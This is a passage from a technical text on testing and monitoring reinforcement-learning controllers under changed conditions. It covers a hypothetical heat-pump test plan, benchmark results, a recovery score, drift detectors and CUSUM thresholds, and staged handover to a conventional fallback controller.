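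If most of the performance comes from simulating ahead, that performance depends on the quality of the simulation. The search can follow a branch for 200 steps, almost 17 hours, before marking it as a recovery. On a real grid, demand and wind power have to be forecast that far ahead, and an unexpected line outage can invalidate the whole branch. The controller can search again after the outage, but it will already have taken the first action of the old plan.

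## How should a policy be tested and monitored for changed conditions?

When a plant changes, the model that a planner or safety filter relies on can become outdated too. Engineers therefore need to test which changes a controller tolerates before installing it, and detect other changes while it runs.

### A test plan for a heating controller

Wibowo and colleagues advise testers to state when a change occurs, which component it alters and how large it is, and to include a reference run without the change. The plan below applies this advice to a hypothetical controller that sets the water temperature of a house's heat pump every half hour. It also adds a conventional controller for comparison and tests changes that were absent from the policy's training.

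1. List the plausible changes for each of the five components of an interaction step.
2. Hold some of them out of training, including at least one whole kind of change.
3. Increase the size of each change until the controller fails.
4. Run a tuned conventional controller under the same changes.
5. Train several policies from different random seeds, and report the worst cases and the spread as well as the average.

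| Component | Training conditions | Held out for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | House at 17–22 °C | House at 12 °C after a holiday |
| Observation | Thermometer error up to 0.5 °C | Reads 1 °C or 2 °C too high |
| Policy implementation | 32-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
| Transition dynamics | Heat pump at 90–110% of rated output | 80% or 60% of rated output; a valve stuck half open |
| Reward | Evening electricity at 1–2 times the daytime price | 4 times the daytime price |

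The stuck valve is the one kind of change that training leaves out entirely. Testers should also combine changes, for example a thermometer that reads 1 °C high with a heat pump at 80%. With the reference run, this makes ten conditions. Every condition should use the same 20 winter weeks, none from the training data, so that differences in weather do not affect the comparison. Testing five policies then takes 1,000 weeks, or 336,000 decisions, which is feasible in a simulator.

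The next table gives invented results for three of the ten conditions, in hours per week below the comfort range.

| Condition | Five learned policies | Average | Tuned conventional controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Heat pump at 80% | 3, 3, 4, 4, 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Thermometer reads 1 °C high | 4, 5, 5, 6, 40 | 12 | 9 |

With the faulty thermometer, four of the five policies beat the conventional controller, and the other leaves the house cold for 40 hours. A researcher who trained only one policy would have an 80% chance of concluding that learning is better, while one who saw only the average of all five would probably conclude that it is slightly worse. An engineer can discard the failed policy, but should then test the chosen one on new weeks and new changes, because the old results were already used to choose it.

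### Robustness to one change says little about another

In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) provide more than 60 simulated tasks in which testers can disturb the observations, reward, actions or environment. In one experiment, they trained PPO without disturbances to make a simulated two-legged body run, then added random noise during testing. Without the noise, the return was 5,751.

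| Noise added during testing | Return, standard deviation 0.10 | Return, standard deviation 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| To the observations | 901 | 616 |
| To the actions | 3,790 | 3,072 |

At a standard deviation of 0.10, action noise reduced the policy's return by 34% and observation noise reduced it by 84%. A tester who had tried only action noise would have missed the much larger drop. These results don't establish that PPO is generally more sensitive to observation noise, because equal standard deviations don't make the two disturbances equally severe.

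Policies that use cameras show the same pattern. *RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared eight algorithms on simulated driving, navigation, walking and manipulation. It trained each policy in one fixed scene, then tested it in altered scenes without further training. The table gives success rates for three of the algorithms on tasks with a robot hand. Wibowo and colleagues estimated the training values from published curves.

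| Algorithm | Training | Strongly changed colours | Camera moved slightly | Camera moved a lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86% | 60% | 71% | 16% |
| SGQN | 89% | 32% | 73% | 51% |
| VRL3 | 90% | 0% | 61% | 22% |

PIE-G uses an image network pretrained on ordinary photographs, which probably helps it recognise objects in new colours. SGQN learns which pixels matter for the decision and coped best with a displaced camera. VRL3 had the highest training success but failed completely when the colours changed. A factory that repaints its walls would therefore need a different algorithm from one where the camera gets knocked out of place. Yuan and colleagues found that no algorithm was best in every test, and none did well at driving on new road layouts. They did not test the policies on real hardware.

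### Comparing with a controller worth beating

A test under changed conditions also needs a good conventional controller for comparison. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, made this comparison in a simulation of software scaling, where a controller decides how many copies of a web service to run. Although this is not a physical plant, it involves a familiar trade-off between breaking service limits with too little capacity and wasting money on too much.

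Six algorithms were trained on demand that drifted randomly, with five seeds each, and tested without retraining on five other demand patterns. The rule-based baseline adjusts the number of copies to keep processor use near 70%. The table gives the average number of service violations per run, with standard deviations across seeds, for the baseline and two of the learned controllers.

| Demand pattern | PPO | SAC | Rule |
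|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, periodic or steadily rising | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random bursts | 13.7 ± 5.6 | 8.1 ± 7.5 | 30.0 |
| One sudden threefold spike | 19.1 ± 17.8 | 18.9 ± 24.6 | 15.0 |

PPO had no violations on three unseen patterns, but neither did the rule, which cost less. These patterns were probably easy, so they are weak evidence that PPO generalises. Under random bursts, PPO had fewer violations than the rule, at 24% higher cost. On the sudden spike, the rule had fewer violations on average than any of the six learned controllers, although the paper's abstract states that the rule trails the best of them there. Results on that pattern vary too much between seeds for a firm ranking.

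Zhang and colleagues call the rule "calibrated", but its 70% target is the standard production setting, not the result of a search. With a lower target of about 56%, the rule would have kept more capacity in reserve and cost roughly as much as PPO, and it might have had fewer violations under bursts. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of PPO's advantage came from learning and how much from spending more. Some of the counts are also suspect, since one algorithm reportedly had 989 violations in a run of 240 steps.

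The heating controller shows how a weak baseline exaggerates a gain. If the learned policy uses 80 kWh a week and a thermostat fixed at 22 °C day and night uses 100 kWh, the policy saves 20%. Compared with a thermostat that lowers the temperature at night and uses 82 kWh, it saves only about 2%. A good baseline also helps to separate a policy's own failure from the extra energy that any controller needs in a leakier house.

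Other researchers can check such comparisons only if the paper describes the task completely. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 security papers and found that only 27 fully specified the states, actions, rewards and dynamics.

### Scoring the recovery after a change

A fixed policy needs only a comparison of its performance with and without the change. If a policy continues to learn, its recovery also matters. Wibowo and colleagues combine several aspects of that recovery in their shift adaptation score (SAS), which runs from 0 to 1. It requires a performance measure Z on the same scale, such as a success rate, and uses these quantities:

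- Z_pre and Z_post, the average performance in a window before and a window after the change
- Z_min and Z_end, the lowest and the final performance in the window after the change
- H, the length of that window
- T, the time from the change until performance reaches a chosen target after its low point

T equals H if performance never reaches the target. It is zero if performance never drops below Z_pre, or never drops below the target. The calculation first moves the average after the change part of the way towards the average before it:

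Z_final = Z_post + (Z_pre − Z_post)(1 − Z_post)/(2 − Z_post)

The score is then

SAS = √(Z_final · Z_end) / [1 + (T/H)(1 − (Z_end − Z_min))(1 − Z_end)]

The denominator lowers the score for a slow recovery, especially if performance is still poor at the end.

In the grid-world experiment described earlier, the DQN policies averaged a success rate of 0.958 before the observation shift and 0.440 after it. Their lowest rate was 0.168 and their final rate was 0.612, and recovery took an average of 127.6 of the 150 episodes. These values give Z_final = 0.440 + 0.518 × 0.56/1.56 = 0.626. The score's numerator is √(0.626 × 0.612) = 0.619 and its denominator is 1 + 0.851 × 0.556 × 0.388 = 1.184, so the score is 0.52. Wibowo and colleagues report 0.53 because they scored each of the five runs separately and then averaged the scores.

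| Component changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Transition dynamics | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

DQN ranks first, A2C second and PPO third when the dynamics change, and this order reverses when the observations change. A2C ranks first when the starting position changes. Scores varied widely between the five runs, so small differences, such as those for policy implementation, may be due to chance.

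The score can favour a controller that loses more performance, because Z_final gives credit for good performance before the change. If one controller drops from 0.9 to 0.5 and another from 0.6 to 0.5, and both stay at 0.5 without reaching the target, the first scores 0.38 and the second 0.34. In the grid world, the recovery target was 0.90, but A2C and PPO had averaged only 0.81 and 0.73 before the change, so they had to exceed their old performance to count as recovered.

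Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate loss separately, as the difference between the last measurement before the change and the first one after it. Each measurement in this experiment is a moving average over 50 episodes, so one new episode can alter it by at most 0.02. The immediate loss therefore looks negligible even where success later collapsed. These problems are good reasons to follow their advice to publish the score's components next to it, along with a reference run without a change.

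### Detecting a change during operation

No test plan covers every change, so a plant also needs a monitor. One common type uses a model trained on normal operation to predict the next measurements, and treats large prediction errors as a warning. For the heating controller, the model might predict the room temperature half an hour ahead from the current room temperature, the weather and the water temperature. If it predicts a rise of 0.5 °C and the room warms by only 0.2 °C, the heat pump may be losing output.

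A monitor of this kind cannot react before the predicted moment arrives. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) points out that forecast length therefore sets a minimum delay, but that slow sensor drift may only become visible in a longer forecast. A constant thermometer bias causes one large error when it first appears. The monitor then misses it, as does a planner's refitted model, though a second thermometer would reveal it.

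Disagreement within an ensemble is another warning sign. An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks usually agree on inputs that resemble the training data and may disagree on others. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compared three ways of estimating uncertainty in simulated tests, and ensembles detected unfamiliar conditions best. Disagreement can give a warning before the controller acts, because it requires no later measurement. However, if a heat pump weakens, every input can stay within its familiar range, and the networks may all make the same wrong forecast.

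Simple statistics can also detect changed conditions. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) use only the average of the readings over an episode and a measure of similarity to the training data. They report accuracy about 5 percentage points above strong competitors, with about 1/600 of the computation.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, including a lunar lander and a humanoid robot, with ten trained policies per task. The paper's own detector combines a model that predicts the next state with one that reconstructs the previous state. With the threshold set to flag 95% of time steps after a fault began, it flagged 12.8% of fault-free steps, the lowest rate of the 15. At that rate, a controller that acts every half hour would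 get about six false warnings a day, and a grid controller that acts every five minutes would get about 37. The rate on a real plant could be quite different.

The backward model brought no measurable benefit, and Mittag and colleagues recommend a version that uses only the forward prediction. Most of the improvement came from averaging the warning score over 20 steps, which makes detection more accurate but slower. Including the controller's action in the model shortened the delay by six steps.

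They also found a flaw in how researchers often test detectors. Prediction errors tend to grow towards the end of an episode even when nothing is wrong, so when scores are compared before and after a fault, this normal growth can be mistaken for detection. Eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find a fault in runs that had none. Comparing each score with the score at the same time step of a fault-free run corrects for this. In an earlier study by Mittag and colleagues, this correction reduced one detector's result from 0.90 to 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. For the house, a faulty afternoon should be compared with a normal afternoon, since the sun can cause forecast errors on any afternoon.

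### Setting the alarm threshold

A single large error may be noise, so many monitors accumulate errors over time. The CUSUM method, which *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) uses in an adaptive form, updates a running total S with each new error z:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − μ₀ − δ)

Here μ₀ is the average of z in normal operation, and δ is an allowance that lets the total S fall back to zero when nothing is wrong. The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold h.

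Suppose the heating monitor's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises their mean to 1. With δ = 0.5, a standard approximation by Siegmund gives these averages:

| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Delay after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 4 | 7 days | 4.2 hours |
| 6 | 54 days | 6.2 hours |
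| 8 | 13 months | 8.2 hours |

Raising the threshold by 2 adds two hours of delay and makes false alarms seven to nine times rarer. A high threshold therefore suits large faults, provided that the plant can tolerate the delay. A fault half as large would take 42 hours to detect at h = 8. False alarms would be more frequent in practice than in the table, because real prediction errors are rarely independent. A sunny afternoon, for example, shifts many of them in the same direction.

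In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) measured both quantities in a simulated game where one agent tells another which landmark to approach. The detectors monitored each episode's return while the agents learned. The researchers changed the reward after 20,000 episodes and averaged the results over three runs.

| Detector | Alarms before the change | Delay after the change |
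|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed returns | 0 | 18,424 episodes in one run; no detection in two |
| Smoothed returns | 298.3 | 103.7 episodes |
| Variability of the smoothed returns | 10.7 | 250.7 episodes |

A detection delay is meaningful only together with the false-alarm rate. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva describe the detector that uses smoothed returns as faster but unstable. Its alarms may not have been responses to the change, because it raised one every 67 episodes on average before the change and about as often afterwards. Random alarms at that rate would also have "detected" the change within about 67 episodes on average. The detector that uses variability sounded only once in about 1,900 episodes before the change, so its alarm after 251 episodes is better evidence of a real response. However, there were only three runs, and the delays varied widely.

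### From advice to limited control

Monitoring protects a plant only if an alarm leads to a safe response. A common approach is to keep a conventional controller ready as a fallback and give the learned policy more authority in stages. The stages below illustrate this approach for the heating controller and do not describe a published deployment.

| Stage | What the policy may do | Reason to continue |
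|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Its proposals go to a log while the conventional controller runs the house | Proposals stay within limits, and false alarms are rare |
| Approved actions | An operator accepts or rejects each proposal | Accepted proposals have the predicted effect |
| Limited authority | It adjusts the conventional controller's water temperature by up to 3 °C, in mild weather | Comfort is at least as good as before, and the fallback has worked in drills |
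| Wider authority | It uses the full range, and an alarm returns control to the fallback | – |

Logging the policy's advice without acting on it is an incomplete test. The proposals do not affect the house, so the log cannot show oscillations or errors that build up through feedback. A proposal that differs from the conventional controller's action is also not necessarily a mistake, as de Jong and colleagues found for power grids.

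A trial period without failures is also limited evidence that a policy is reliable. Thirty days without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 10% per day. Excluding a rate above 1% takes about 300 such days. A trial run in spring also provides little evidence of how the policy will perform in January, so the policy's authority should depend on the conditions in which it has already performed reliably.

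Paudel describes a system of this kind that Gurău and colleagues built for a mobile robot in 2018. It records how well the robot has detected pedestrians at each location. When the robot returns, the system uses that record, and how bad each kind of mistake would be, to decide whether to let the robot drive or hand control to a person. The same reasoning applies to heating. If the conventional controller costs €1 a day more to run than the policy, and a failure of the policy costs €50, the conventional controller is the better choice whenever the chance of failure that day exceeds 2%. Paudel cautions that relying on people to take over may be impractical, which is one reason to prefer an automatic fallback.

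The fallback must not depend on the part that failed, such as a biased thermometer. Engineers should also test the fallback from the bad states a failing policy might leave the plant in, as well as from normal operation.

The plant must also withstand the detection delay. If a poorly heated house cools by 0.3 °C per hour, a six-hour delay makes it about 2 °C colder, which is unpleasant but tolerable. Grid2Op disconnects an overloaded line after 15 minutes, so a statistical alarm may come too late. A grid controller also needs a direct trigger, such as a measured line loading above its limit.

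Control should return to the policy only after the readings have been normal for some time, because otherwise the two controllers may alternate every few minutes. If engineers retrain the policy after an alarm, it is in effect a new controller, so they should repeat the test plan, including the original conditions, before putting it back in control.
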